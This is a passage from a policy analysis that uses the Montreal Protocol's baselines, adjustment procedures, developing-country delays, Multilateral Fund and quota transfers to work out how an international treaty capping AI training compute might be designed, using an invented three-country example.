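| Average of this year and the previous two | 3,120,000 | 1,040,000 | 26,000 |
| Use this year | 6,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 50,000 |
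| Use two years from now | 37,500,000 | 12,500,000 | 312,500 |
| Equal share per person of this year's total | 1,725,000 | 5,750,000 | 575,000 |

Using a past year as the base favours countries that built early. The table doesn't show this because it has every country growing at the same rate. If A's use had doubled each year while B's quadrupled, A would have used 1.5 million chip-years two years ago and B 125,000. That is a ratio of twelve to one, compared with three to one now. B would see that base year as locking in a lead that B was quickly closing.

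A future base year favours whoever can buy chips fastest, which probably means A. It also encourages countries to inflate their baselines, as the HCFC example shows. At this growth rate, a base year two years away would permit more than six times today's compute.

A three-year average is harder to inflate than a single base year, because a surge in one year raises the baseline by only a third as much. It also softens the effect of an unusually bad year. But averaging does much less when use is growing fast. If use multiplies by 2.5 each year, the latest year accounts for 64% of the three-year total, compared with about 35% at CFC growth rates. A country that wanted a bigger quota would concentrate on raising its use in the last year.

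Under a per-person formula, A would lose 71% of its compute, while B would get nearly three times as much as it uses now and C more than eleven times as much. A would have little reason to sign. There is also a safety problem, because C's quota would rise from enough for three large runs to enough for about 36. C doesn't have the chips to do them all, but it could rent more. The Protocol mostly used population as a ceiling, and that could work for compute too, with each country getting a quota based on past use, up to a maximum per person.

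Much of the difficulty arises because the base year determines both how much the world may use and how much of that each country gets. The Soviet proposal of 1986 separated the two by fixing a world total first. A compute treaty could do the same, but then divide the total by each country's share of use in a past year. If all three countries had grown at the same rate, they could keep today's total of 8.05 million chip-years and their present shares, even with a base year two years old. No country could inflate its record, and none would face an accidental cut of 84%. But if B had grown faster than A, as in the earlier case, B would get about 0.6 million chip-years instead of 2 million, so countries would still have reason to dispute the base year.

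For simplicity, the example of A, B and C keeps this year's use as each country's baseline. A real treaty would rely on records at least several months old.

### Data centres under construction

Companies with half-built data centres will ask for an exception like Article 2(6), the Soviet clause. Suppose A, which has 12 million chips, is building sites for another 18 million, enough to grow its compute 2.5 times in the next year at the same level of use. Counting those sites would raise its baseline from 6 million to 15 million chip-years, so a freeze with this exception would allow a full year of growth at the old rate. The Soviet clause was tolerable in a market growing by about 6% a year, but the same clause could cancel most of a limit on compute.

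The Protocol's conditions would help narrow it. A per-person ceiling of 25 chip-years per 1,000 people would let A add only 1.5 million chip-years. It would not restrict B, which uses 2 per 1,000 and could count everything it was building. The deadline would have to be much shorter than the three years and three months the Soviet Union got, since compute would grow more than fifteenfold in that time. Because few countries write private data centres into legislation, a treaty would need other proof that a project was real. Signed orders for a stated number of chips would be better evidence than a building permit, since the owner of an empty building can wait and fill it with faster chips.

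Unfinished data centres also have a weaker case for an exception than CFC plants did. If a budget leaves out inference, their owners can still use them to serve customers, though that adds to the chips that companies could quietly switch to training.

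## Setting the timetable and changing it later

Once countries have baselines, a treaty needs a timetable for cuts from them. The Montreal Protocol's first timetable for CFCs lasted less than three years before the Parties replaced it with a stricter one, which they replaced two years later. They could move this fast because they can tighten the limits at a meeting, without every country having to ratify a new text. A compute budget would need an even faster procedure, since developers need less compute every year to reach a given capability.

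### From a 50% cut to a ban

The 1987 text had only three steps for developed countries' CFCs: the freeze in 1989, a cut to 80% of the 1986 level from July 1993 and a cut to 50% from July 1998. In London in June 1990, the Parties agreed to end production and consumption by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they moved the end date to 1 January 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

The table gives the yearly limit for a developed country under each version, as a share of its 1986 level.

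| Year | 1987 text | After London | After Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1998 | 80%, then 50% from July | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Over these seven years, the 1987 text would have let a country use a total of 4.85 times its 1986 amount. The London version allowed 2.25 times that amount, and the Copenhagen version allowed 0.5 times, not counting the essential uses that UNEP's *Annex A* still lists as possible exceptions.

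The 1987 negotiators made it harder to cancel a planned cut than to add a new one. Under the original Article 2, as UNEP reproduces it, the 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the Parties voting, accounting for at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Adding a further cut also took a two-thirds vote, but the Parties in favour had to account for only half of total consumption.

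### Adjustments and amendments

The Parties can change the treaty by adjustment or by amendment, and only an adjustment can bind a country that opposes the change.

An adjustment changes the numbers for chemicals already on the treaty's list. Under Article 2(9), the Parties can bring a reduction forward, make it deeper, or revise a chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The secretariat has to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The Parties must try to reach consensus and can vote only if that fails. The decision binds every Party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. The Copenhagen phase-out was an adjustment. *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* reproduces the decision, which replaced four paragraphs of Article 2A with two.

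An amendment adds a chemical or changes the treaty's rules, and it binds only the countries that ratify it. HFCs were not among the chemicals the treaty controlled, so limiting them required an amendment. The Parties adopted it in Kigali in October 2016. The United States ratified it in September 2022, and by January 2026, 172 of the 198 Parties had done so.

A compute treaty would have to decide early which changes can be made by adjustment and which need an amendment. Suppose it limits training, and developers then get dangerous results by running models for longer. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that this might force governments to monitor inference as well. If adding inference took an amendment, any country that benefited from the gap could decline to ratify. Negotiators could avoid the problem by listing all AI computation from the start and giving inference a weight of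 zero. The Parties could then raise the weight by adjustment, as the Montreal Protocol's Parties can revise an ozone-depleting potential.

The 1987 rule for adjustments required support from two thirds of the Parties voting, representing at least half of total consumption, so countries that used more than half the CFCs could block any adjustment. The current text, published by UNEP, instead requires two thirds of the Parties voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.

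Roughly 150 of the 198 Parties are developing countries. If everyone votes, a proposal needs 132 votes, at least 84 of them from developing countries, which is already a majority of that group. Only the separate majority required among the other 48 or so therefore adds a constraint, and 24 of them can block a change. Luxembourg's vote counts as much as that of the United States.

In practice the Parties have relied on consensus, as they did in 2007 when they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs. The possibility of a vote probably helps them agree, because a government that holds out knows the others could go ahead anyway.

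### The assessment panels

UNEP's *Article 6* requires the Parties to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990. They convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. One panel covers the science of the ozone layer, another covers the environmental effects of ozone loss, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes and their costs. UNEP records that two panels merged in 1990 to form the third.

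The early reports arrived in time for the major decisions. The first came out in 1989, and the terms of reference published by UNEP required the secretariat to send governments a combined version at least eight months before the London meeting. The next set followed in November and December 1991, a year before the Copenhagen meeting. The panels only reported findings, which a working group of the Parties turned into recommendations. The Parties then made the decisions.

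In Copenhagen the Parties also asked the technology panel, in UNEP's *Decision IV/13*, to report every year on progress in replacing the controlled substances. The full assessments have continued at longer intervals. *Assessment Panels*, an archived page from the treaty's secretariat, lists those for 1994, 1998 and 2002. The next full assessment is due by the end of 2026.

The full cycle would be too slow for compute. The Copenhagen limit of 25% took effect about 25 months after the reports behind it. If the FLOP developers need for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a compute limit based on data that old would be about ten times too loose. After four years it would be 81 times too loose. The technology panel's yearly reports are a better model.

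### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

A company that replaces the CFC-12 in its refrigerators with a chlorine-free chemical stops harming the ozone layer. Research on substitutes therefore helped the treaty by making deeper cuts easier to accept. Research on AI algorithms, however, undermines a compute limit if the danger comes from capability, because each improvement makes every FLOP in the quota more dangerous.

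Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient, 1,000 chip-years do the work that 3,000 did before. The gain also includes improvements in training data.

The run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP from the earlier example takes 16,000 chip-years today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same result would take about 5,300 chip-years after one year, 1,800 after two and 590 after three. Country C's 50,000 chip-years, enough for three such runs now, would then be enough for 84. To keep effective compute constant, the treaty would have to cut every budget by two thirds each year. Country A's budget would fall from 6 million chip-years to 2 million, then 670,000, then 220,000.

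The 1987 timetable would be far too slow at this pace. It froze CFCs for four years and then cut them by 20%. A compute budget on the same schedule would, even after that cut, allow about 65 times as much effective compute at the start of the fifth year as on the day of the freeze.

The Parties could get the same result by changing the Protocol's weights. If they tripled the number of units that each chip-year uses up, A's quota would stay at 6 million units but cover only 2 million chip-years. A government might find this easier to defend at home than a 67% cut to its quota. The change would also make clear that the reduction in chip-years offsets better algorithms.

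Neither method works indefinitely. Scher and colleagues point out that if efficiency improves threefold a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring also shrinks threefold a year, so their limit of 16 H100s for undeclared clusters would fall below one chip within three years. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. This is the main reason for the research restrictions in the MIRI draft. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress.

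### How fast efficiency improves

The threefold figure comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually longest phase of training. Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two to six times a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pools four estimates and gets about 2.5. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get about six, and Epoch AI's best guess is ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) calculates 16 to 60 from recent models and forecasts about 20 for the following year, though the institute's treaty draft, published a month earlier, used three.

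The table shows what each central estimate would mean for a budget. The last column gives the chip-years needed after three years to match today's 16,000 chip-year run.

| Source | Gain per year | Range | Yearly cut to hold effective compute level | Chip-years after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 60% | 1,000 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | not given | 67% | 590 |
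| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | 83% | 74 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | 90% | 16 |
| MIRI | 20× | 2–200× | 95% | 2 |

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Tadepalli relies mainly on the falling cost of running models, which matters less for a training budget. MIRI looks at catch-up, the least training compute any model has needed to match a capability others already had. That is the right quantity for a treaty meant to keep a known capability out of reach, but the estimate depends on benchmark scores, which developers can raise by training for the tests.

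The data are also limited, because companies rarely publish their training compute. Ho and colleagues had to use three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute improves a model. One family implies that efficiency improves fourfold a year and another twentyfold. A treaty that made countries report the compute behind each large run would provide some of the missing data. But a company that found a tenfold efficiency improvement would have a reason to hide it, since a panel that learned of it would recommend cutting everyone's quota.

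The gains also might not continue under a cap. Epoch AI attributes many of them to better data, some of which comes from larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. If a treaty stopped countries from training larger models, developers would have no new larger models to imitate.

Some algorithmic improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two such changes account for 88% of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a log scale. If so, much of the measured progress came from scaling up, and cutting the budget by two thirds each year would shrink effective compute instead of holding it level. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* similarly reports that the largest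 past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The evidence is weak, though. The 88% figure extrapolates to 10^23 FLOP from experiments that used at most 10^18, and Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute.

A wrong guess would cause problems in either direction. Suppose negotiators assume threefold yearly gains and cut budgets by two thirds a year. If the gains are actually tenfold, effective compute grows 37-fold in three years. If they are twofold, effective compute falls to 30% of its starting level over the same period, and companies lose research that the treaty was never intended to stop. Any fixed percentage would need yearly correction.

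### When to loosen the limit

Whether a compute budget should fall, stay level or rise depends on what governments want from it. Keeping capabilities roughly where they are requires a falling budget, because a level one only slows progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with threefold annual gains in efficiency, that makes effective compute grow fifteenfold a year. If the largest runs stopped growing, efficiency gains would still triple effective compute every year. A rising budget makes sense once developers can show that more capable models are safe. CFCs offer no precedent for this, because they do not become safer over time.

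Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties he surveys, including the Montreal Protocol, sets criteria for declaring its goal achieved and ending the treaty. He then grades possible conditions for raising a limit on training compute by how accurately they track the risk, how easily countries can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have precedents.

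A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is unrelated to whether AI has become safer. An absence of AI incidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones. The only condition that Finke grades high on accuracy is progress in preparedness, meaning safety research plus society's readiness for accidents, misuse and job losses, but it is hard to define. He describes a system whose safeguards held up when testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

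Finke therefore recommends postponing the definition. Countries would accept the limit for five years and set up an organization to propose conditions for raising it. If they could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Postponing is sensible, since nobody can write a good safety test for models that don't exist yet. But an extension needs agreement, so a country that wants to resume large training runs can refuse. Under the 1987 Protocol, by contrast, the 50% cut would happen unless a large majority stopped it. A compute treaty could similarly keep the limit until a large majority votes to raise it, though some governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

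The increase would also have to be gradual, as Finke proposes. If A's budget had fallen by two thirds a year for five years, it would be about 25,000 chip-years. Restoring the original 6 million at once would increase A's effective compute 243-fold.

### Should a majority be able to bind everyone?

The best argument for a binding vote is that it is faster than ratification. The United States took almost six years to ratify the Kigali Amendment. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the compute needed for a given result would fall by a factor of more than 600 in that time. A treaty that needed ratification for every change would always have an obsolete limit, and each country would have an incentive to ratify late.

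But compute matters far more to governments than refrigerants did. If a compute treaty used the Protocol's current double majority, countries with no AI industry could vote to cut the budgets of the few that have one. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other areas, and warns that a treaty that leaves them too little room to adjust makes violations more likely.

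Linking votes to consumption, as in 1987, would help the largest country most. In the invented example, A has about 75% of the compute, so it could block any decision and could join with C to impose cuts on B. Scher and colleagues would leave decisions to a small council that starts with the United States and China, arguing that a treaty is easier to change when fewer countries have to agree. That would protect both A and B but give C no say.

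With an automatic schedule, a large country could be outvoted less often. The treaty could cut budgets by two thirds every year, and the Parties would vote only to change the rate after the panel's yearly report. Slowing the cuts could require a larger majority than speeding them up, as in 1987, and either change could require the largest users' consent. A and B would then know the schedule before they signed, and C could not use its vote to impose a harsher one.

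A country that loses a vote can also leave. The Protocol allows withdrawal only after four years and with a year's notice, and no country has used the clause. For AI, Finke recommends four months' notice, because members would need time to respond if an outsider began building a frontier data centre. The fastest construction of one so far took about four months. A large country that already has the chips could start a forbidden training run the day its notice expired, so the others would gain little by outvoting it on a cut it was determined to resist.

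## Giving developing countries more time

The CFC deadlines of the early 1990s applied only to developed countries. Developing countries could wait at least ten years longer, and from 1991 developed countries paid for much of the developing countries' switch to substitutes. Article 5 of the Protocol sets out these terms, so diplomats call the countries that qualify "Article 5 countries".

### Who qualified

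Under the original Article 5 (published by UNEP), a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person per year, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, could meet each limit ten years later than a developed country. Its consumption could grow during the delay, but not above 0.3 kg per person. After the delay, its limits were percentages of its average consumption in 1995–1997, or of 0.3 kg per person if that was lower.

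Suppose a country of 50 million people used 9,000 tonnes in 1995, 10,000 in 1996 and 11,000 in 1997. Its ceiling during the delay was 15,000 tonnes and its baseline was 10,000. It could legally use 14,000 tonnes in 1998, but its limit fell to 10,000 when its freeze began in July 1999.

The ceiling of 0.3 kg per person a year was very generous to populous countries. China had about 1.1 billion people when the treaty was signed, so its ceiling was roughly 330,000 tonnes a year, more than the whole European Community's use of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1986.

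Originally, a country's consumption also determined its baseline for production, which was a problem for any country that exported much of its output. The Parties later gave producers a separate baseline, equal to their average production in 1995–1997 or 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower (*Adjustments to Annex A of The Montreal Protocol*, International Environmental Agreements Database, 1997).

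The delay for CFCs also turned out to be longer than ten years. Developed countries agreed in 1992 to stop by 1996, but the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1995) records that developing countries' ten years would run from the slower timetable agreed in London in 1990. Developing countries therefore had to cut to 50% of their baseline in 2005 and to 15% in 2007, and stop in 2010, fourteen years after developed countries.

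### Supplying basic domestic needs

Many developing countries had no CFC factories. If developed countries had cut production as fast as consumption, these importers might have been unable to buy the CFCs they were still allowed to use. The original Article 2 therefore let a developed country's factories exceed their limits by 10% of their 1986 output at first, and by 15% once the 50% cut applied. The extra was for the "basic domestic needs" of Article 5 countries (their own demand), or for moving production between countries to save costs.

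Because the allowance was a share of 1986 output, it didn't shrink as the limits fell. A country that made 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could make 65,000 when its limit was 50%. After the ban in 1996, it could still make 15,000 tonnes for developing countries.

DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, lists continuing legal production among the causes of CFC smuggling in the 1990s. As long as some factories could legally make CFCs, a customs officer who found a cylinder of them could not assume it was contraband.

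### The bargain of 1990

The delay alone persuaded few developing countries to join. According to DeSombre, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them that had joined by the time of the London negotiations. China and India had stayed out, and by one forecast they would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. The treaty's ban on trade with non-members put pressure on countries that imported CFCs, but China and India could make their own.

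In the 1987 text, the Parties had promised aid only in general terms, without specifying who would pay or how much. In London they agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay the "incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra cost of switching to substitutes. China joined soon afterwards, India followed in 1992, and almost all the other developing countries eventually joined. That is fairly strong evidence that the money mattered more than the extra time. But the trade ban also hurt non-members more as more countries joined, so the Fund was not the only reason.

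According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), India worried about depending on developed countries for technology as well as about money. Those countries wanted to protect their companies' patents. The London text therefore requires the transfer of substitutes and technology in addition to money.

Paragraph 5 of the Montreal Protocol's current Article 5, published by UNEP, states that developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" effective finance and technology transfer. Paragraph 6 lets a country notify the secretariat that it has taken "all practicable steps" and still can't comply because finance or technology fell short. The next Meeting of the Parties then decides what to do. Until it does, paragraph 7 protects the country from the treaty's procedures for dealing with breaches.

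A country that uses these paragraphs gets a hearing and some temporary protection, but its limit remains, and the Parties could decide that it has to comply. The paragraphs still gave developing countries something to bargain with. When the Fund's next budget was under negotiation in 1999, Malaysia warned that it would have to delay its CFC phase-out unless more money arrived.

### What the Fund paid for

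The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $160 million for 1991–1993 and between $450 million and $573 million for each three-year period from 1994 to 2023. Its budget for 2024–2026 is $965 million. According to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, by 2025 donors had pledged $5.14 billion in total and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion.

The money has gone to more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries. Some converted factories to substitutes. Others set up the government offices that run the quotas, trained customs officers and refrigeration technicians, or helped draft laws. The Fund credits its work with ending about 510,000 tonnes of production and consumption, weighted by ozone-depleting potential. It has approved about $4.49 billion, or $8,800 a tonne. The true cost per tonne is somewhat lower because some of that money is for HFCs, which hardly affect ozone. Some of the money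 returned to donor countries. DeSombre notes that much of it was spent on equipment, chemicals and expertise from companies in developed countries.

An Executive Committee decides which projects to fund. Seven members come from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. So donors can't impose conditions and recipients can't award themselves money without the support of most members from the other group.

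The Fund's finances are now less secure. In early November 2026 the Parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, but allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that only $360 million of it is new money and the rest is carried over. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* shows that the previous budget included $525.6 million in new contributions, so these have fallen by almost a third. The treaty's technology panel had estimated the need at $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion, according to a July record from the Ozone Secretariat. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that many delegates complained that $695 million was too low. Most developing countries face their first cut in HFCs in 2029 and a ban on HCFCs in 2030, apart from small amounts for uses such as servicing old equipment, and a country that misses either deadline could cite paragraph 6.

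### What happened during the delay

The large producers used the delay to expand. DeSombre found that they raised their consumption throughout the years before the 1999 freeze, and China was making 90% of the world's halons by the end of the decade. They had good reason to expand because the chemicals were cheap, the Fund would probably pay for the eventual switch, and higher use in the base years meant a higher baseline. Each extra tonne of CFCs used in 1995, 1996 or 1997 added a third of a tonne to the baseline and about 2.3 tonnes to the country's total quota up to 2009.

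The Fund's early rules made this worse. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, which the rules allowed. The Executive Committee then required countries to show that their total consumption of a chemical was falling before it would pay to close or convert a plant. It also refused to pay to close or convert plants built after August 1995.

Some of the growth came from companies based in developed countries. DeSombre describes joint ventures that let these companies continue making CFCs in Article 5 countries, and cites researchers who argue that the ventures raised CFC use above what it would otherwise have been.

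Even so, developing countries as a group probably stayed far below the ceiling, so the phase-out dates and baselines limited their consumption more than the ceiling did. They had about 4.5 billion people in the mid-1990s, so 0.3 kg per person would have allowed 1.35 million tonnes of consumption a year. That is more than double the 510,000 tonnes that the Fund reports eliminating, a figure that includes production as well as consumption and covers many other chemicals.

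Most of the trade in CFCs had ended by the time of the 2010 ban, and the Fund describes the phase-out in Article 5 countries as complete. But the ban did not stop every factory. In 2018 scientists reported an unexpected rise in CFC-11 emissions, which the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced to illegal production in China. The Stimson Center notes that China took some action against it.

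### Two groups of developing countries

When the Parties added HFCs to the treaty in Kigali in 2016, they split the developing countries into two groups. The first includes China and most of the others. The second consists of India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states, hot countries where many people are likely to buy their first air conditioners in the coming decades. The table gives the yearly limits as a share of each country's baseline.

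| Limit | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | from 2024 | from 2028 |
| 90% | from 2029 | from 2032 |
| Further cuts | 70% from 2035, 50% from 2040 | 80% from 2037, 70% from 2042 |
| Final limit | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

From 2028 to 2046, a country in the second group may use a total of 16 times its yearly baseline, compared with 12.8 times for the first group. In return for the extra time, its final limit is slightly lower.

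The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all Parties have met their first limits. It also reports that HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023. For most of these countries, the base years had ended in December 2022 and the freeze had not yet started. Inflated baselines would produce this pattern, but importers might also have been using up stocks they had built up during the pandemic, or substitutes might have been spreading quickly.

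### A per-person rule for compute

In the invented example of countries A, B and C, a treaty with the same rule might delay the limits for any developing country that uses less than 0.003 chip-years per person, and cap its use at that level during the delay.

| Country | Chip-years per person | Use now | Ceiling during the delay | Possible large runs at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 6,000,000 | no delay | no delay |
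| B | 0.002 | 2,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 187 |
| C | 0.0005 | 50,000 | 300,000 | 19 |

B qualifies although it is the second-largest user, with a quarter of the total. It could grow by half, and C could grow sixfold. If A froze its use, the world total would still rise by 16%. If A halved its use, the total would fall by 22%.

The ceiling hardly mattered for CFCs, but it would matter almost at once for compute. The CFC market grew by 6% a year in the 1980s, a rate that produces 1.8-fold growth in ten years. Compute growing 2.5-fold a year would grow that much in under eight months. At that rate, B would reach its ceiling in a little over five months and C in two years, so the length of the delay would make little difference to how much compute either could use in a year.

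Better algorithms make a long delay even harder to defend. If they cut the FLOP needed for a given result by two thirds each year, C's 300,000 chip-years would do the work of 2.7 million after two years and of nearly 18 billion after ten. If A's budget fell by two thirds a year to offset the improvement while the ceiling stayed fixed, A would have 2 million chip-years after the first year and B could use 3 million.

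The ceiling would therefore have to fall at the same rate as A's budget. B's ceiling after one year would then be 1 million chip-years, half of what it uses now, which is hardly a delay. The arrangement would amount to setting B's quota at 1.5 times what its past use would give it, and C's at six times. Negotiators may find it simpler to agree on those larger shares openly.

### The case for a delay

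The fairness argument was strong for CFCs. The industrialized countries had caused most of the damage and already enjoyed the benefits, and the treaty asked latecomers to give up a cheap chemical before they had made much use of it. Compute has a similar gap in benefits, since A uses ten times as much per person as B. But A's past training runs have not used up a shared capacity, as past CFC emissions did by adding chlorine to the stratosphere, so the argument about damage doesn't apply in the same way.

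A budget that left out inference would also take less from poor countries than a CFC ban would have, since C could still run existing models. But C would lose the chance to train its own, including models for its own languages, and would have to rely on companies in A. India raised much the same worry about refrigerants.

The need to get countries to join is a better argument for special treatment, though not necessarily for a delay. A treaty without B would leave out a quarter of the compute in the example, just as an ozone treaty without China and India would eventually have failed. But the delay offered in 1987 did not persuade China to join, and B would want to know how much it would be paid for joining.

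Of the arguments for giving developing countries more time, the one based on their small past use is the weakest for compute, because C's 0.6% of the total is already enough for three large runs a year.

### Where the largest runs would go

B and C together could use another 1.25 million chip-years before reaching their ceilings, enough for 78 large runs. If A had to halve its use, its companies would lose 187 runs a year and look to do them elsewhere.

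C is unlikely to reach its ceiling by itself. With chips busy half the time, it would need 600,000 chips, and it has 100,000. At about $31,000 each, the other 500,000 would cost nearly $16 billion, not counting buildings. The most likely investors are companies from A, through subsidiaries or joint ventures like those that kept CFC production going in the 1990s. A would then report a cut and C would report permitted growth, even though the same engineers might be training the same models.

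Moving a training run to another country could make it more dangerous if the new host had fewer inspectors or weaker rules for securing models, whereas CFCs did the same harm wherever they were made. Charging the compute to the country where the developer's parent company is based would block the easiest way around a compute budget. It would do less to stop researchers from leaving country A and founding a company in country C.

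### Alternatives to a full delay

Alternatively, the treaty could give developing countries more time to limit their total use but apply the rules for large runs to everyone from the start. If it banned runs above 10^25 FLOP, or about 320 chip-years, C could still use its 300,000 chip-years on more than 900 smaller runs. That would be plenty for most research and for specialized models, and a company from A would gain nothing by moving a banned run to C. As algorithms improved, the treaty would have to lower the threshold for everyone.

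B would object that an equal ban would preserve A's lead, because A has already trained its large models and would keep them. The Protocol answered a similar complaint by transferring substitutes, which are harmless to share, but sharing A's best models could spread the capabilities that worry governments. A could instead sell access to the models while keeping the model files, but B would then depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

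Paid access to shared compute would suit C better. Under a version of the Protocol's rule on basic domestic needs, A's data centres could exceed their limit by 15% of A's baseline, or 900,000 chip-years, to serve developing countries. That would be enough to use all of C's unused allowance and about two thirds of B's. Work done for C would count as C's consumption, but it would run in data centres that inspectors already visit, and the operator could refuse runs above the threshold. A would have to check that customers from C were not fronts for A's own companies.

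Access of this kind would cost far more than the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. If a $31,000 chip lasts five years and is busy half the time, a chip-year of use costs about $13,000, including electricity. Filling C's unused room would take $3.3 billion a year, whereas donors have pledged $5.14 billion to the Fund in total. The Fund also paid mostly for changes that a factory had to make only once. Compute has no substitute that a country can switch to, so someone would have to pay every year.

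Developing countries would probably ask for an equivalent of paragraphs 5 to 7, so that they need not comply if the promised compute never arrived. Suspending enforcement for a year until the next meeting did little harm with CFCs, but in a year C could do three large runs on the chips it already has. A compute treaty could let a country exceed its total when donors failed to deliver, but the limit on single runs would have to stay in force.

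## Sharing quotas among companies and transferring them between countries

The Montreal Protocol sets quotas for countries, but companies make and import the chemicals. Each government therefore had to divide its quota among its companies, and the treaty let it choose how. A government could also transfer part of its production quota to another country. Trading quotas between companies or countries suited CFCs better than it would suit compute, because it can matter a great deal who holds a compute quota.

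### Company allowances

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the American quota into allowances measured in kilograms and, from 1989, gave them to companies according to their 1986 market shares. Mullins (1997), in *Lessons from Existing Trading Systems for International Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading*, counts five CFC producers, three halon producers, 14 CFC importers and six halon importers among the recipients.

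According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1995), companies used up allowances when they produced or imported a chemical. There were two kinds, consumption and production allowances, to match the treaty's two limits. Importing a kilogram required a consumption allowance. Under the definitions reproduced on CustomsMobile, producing a kilogram required both. Unused allowances lapsed at the end of the year, but companies could store the chemicals themselves.

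A company could also sell its allowances by telling the EPA what it was selling and to whom. The agency checked that the seller had enough and replied within three working days. Companies could swap allowances between chemicals in the same group, adjusted for ozone-depleting potential, so a company with falling sales of CFC-11 could make more CFC-12. The EPA cancelled 1% of each trade, because the law required trading to cut the total by more than the quotas alone would have.

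The allowances were valuable because the supply of CFCs was shrinking, so the government had given the existing companies a windfall. It taxed the chemicals to take back some of the windfall. Singapore reduced the windfall by auctioning half of its allowances.

The European Commission also gave each producer a quota based on its output in 1986 or 1989, depending on the chemical. Producers could trade quotas within the Community or with companies in any other country that had joined the treaty. The Commission and the member states involved had to approve international transfers beforehand. Mullins reports that the Commission refused one or two because they covered future years for which it had not yet clearly defined quotas.

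The two American allowances would fit compute well. The operator of a data centre would use up production allowances, and the developer who ordered the work would use up consumption allowances. If a developer rented chips abroad, the two allowances would come from different countries' quotas.

Giving the allowances away would be expensive. At a guessed price of $1,000 per chip-year, A's 6 million allowances would be worth $6 billion a year to the companies that received them. Free allowances would also favour the companies that had done the most training in the base year.

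Trading between companies could also make large runs possible in a small country. Suppose C splits its 50,000 chip-years equally among five laboratories. None of them could do a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which takes 16,000 chip-years. If they can sell chip-years to one another, C could do three such runs.

### The rules for transfers between countries

A chemical plant running at half capacity still has most of its staff and equipment costs. Suppose two countries each have one plant that made 20,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. When their limits fall to 50%, each plant makes 10,000 tonnes. If one country transfers its quota to the other, one plant can close and the other can run at full capacity. The treaty calls this kind of transfer industrial rationalization.

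The original Article 2, reproduced by UNEP, allowed transfers between countries mainly for small producers. A country that had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, could give production quota to any other country or receive it from one. Their total production had to stay within their combined limit. Apart from these transfers, larger producers could exceed their limits only by 10% or 15%, an allowance that also covered developing countries' basic domestic needs.

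In London in 1990 the Parties removed the size limit. The current rule, also published by UNEP, lets any Party transfer any portion of its production quota for one or more control periods (usually calendar years), and no longer requires a particular purpose. The two countries' combined production of each group of chemicals must still stay within their combined limit, and both must notify the secretariat by the time of the transfer. A transfer works like a loan because it covers stated years and leaves both countries' baselines unchanged.

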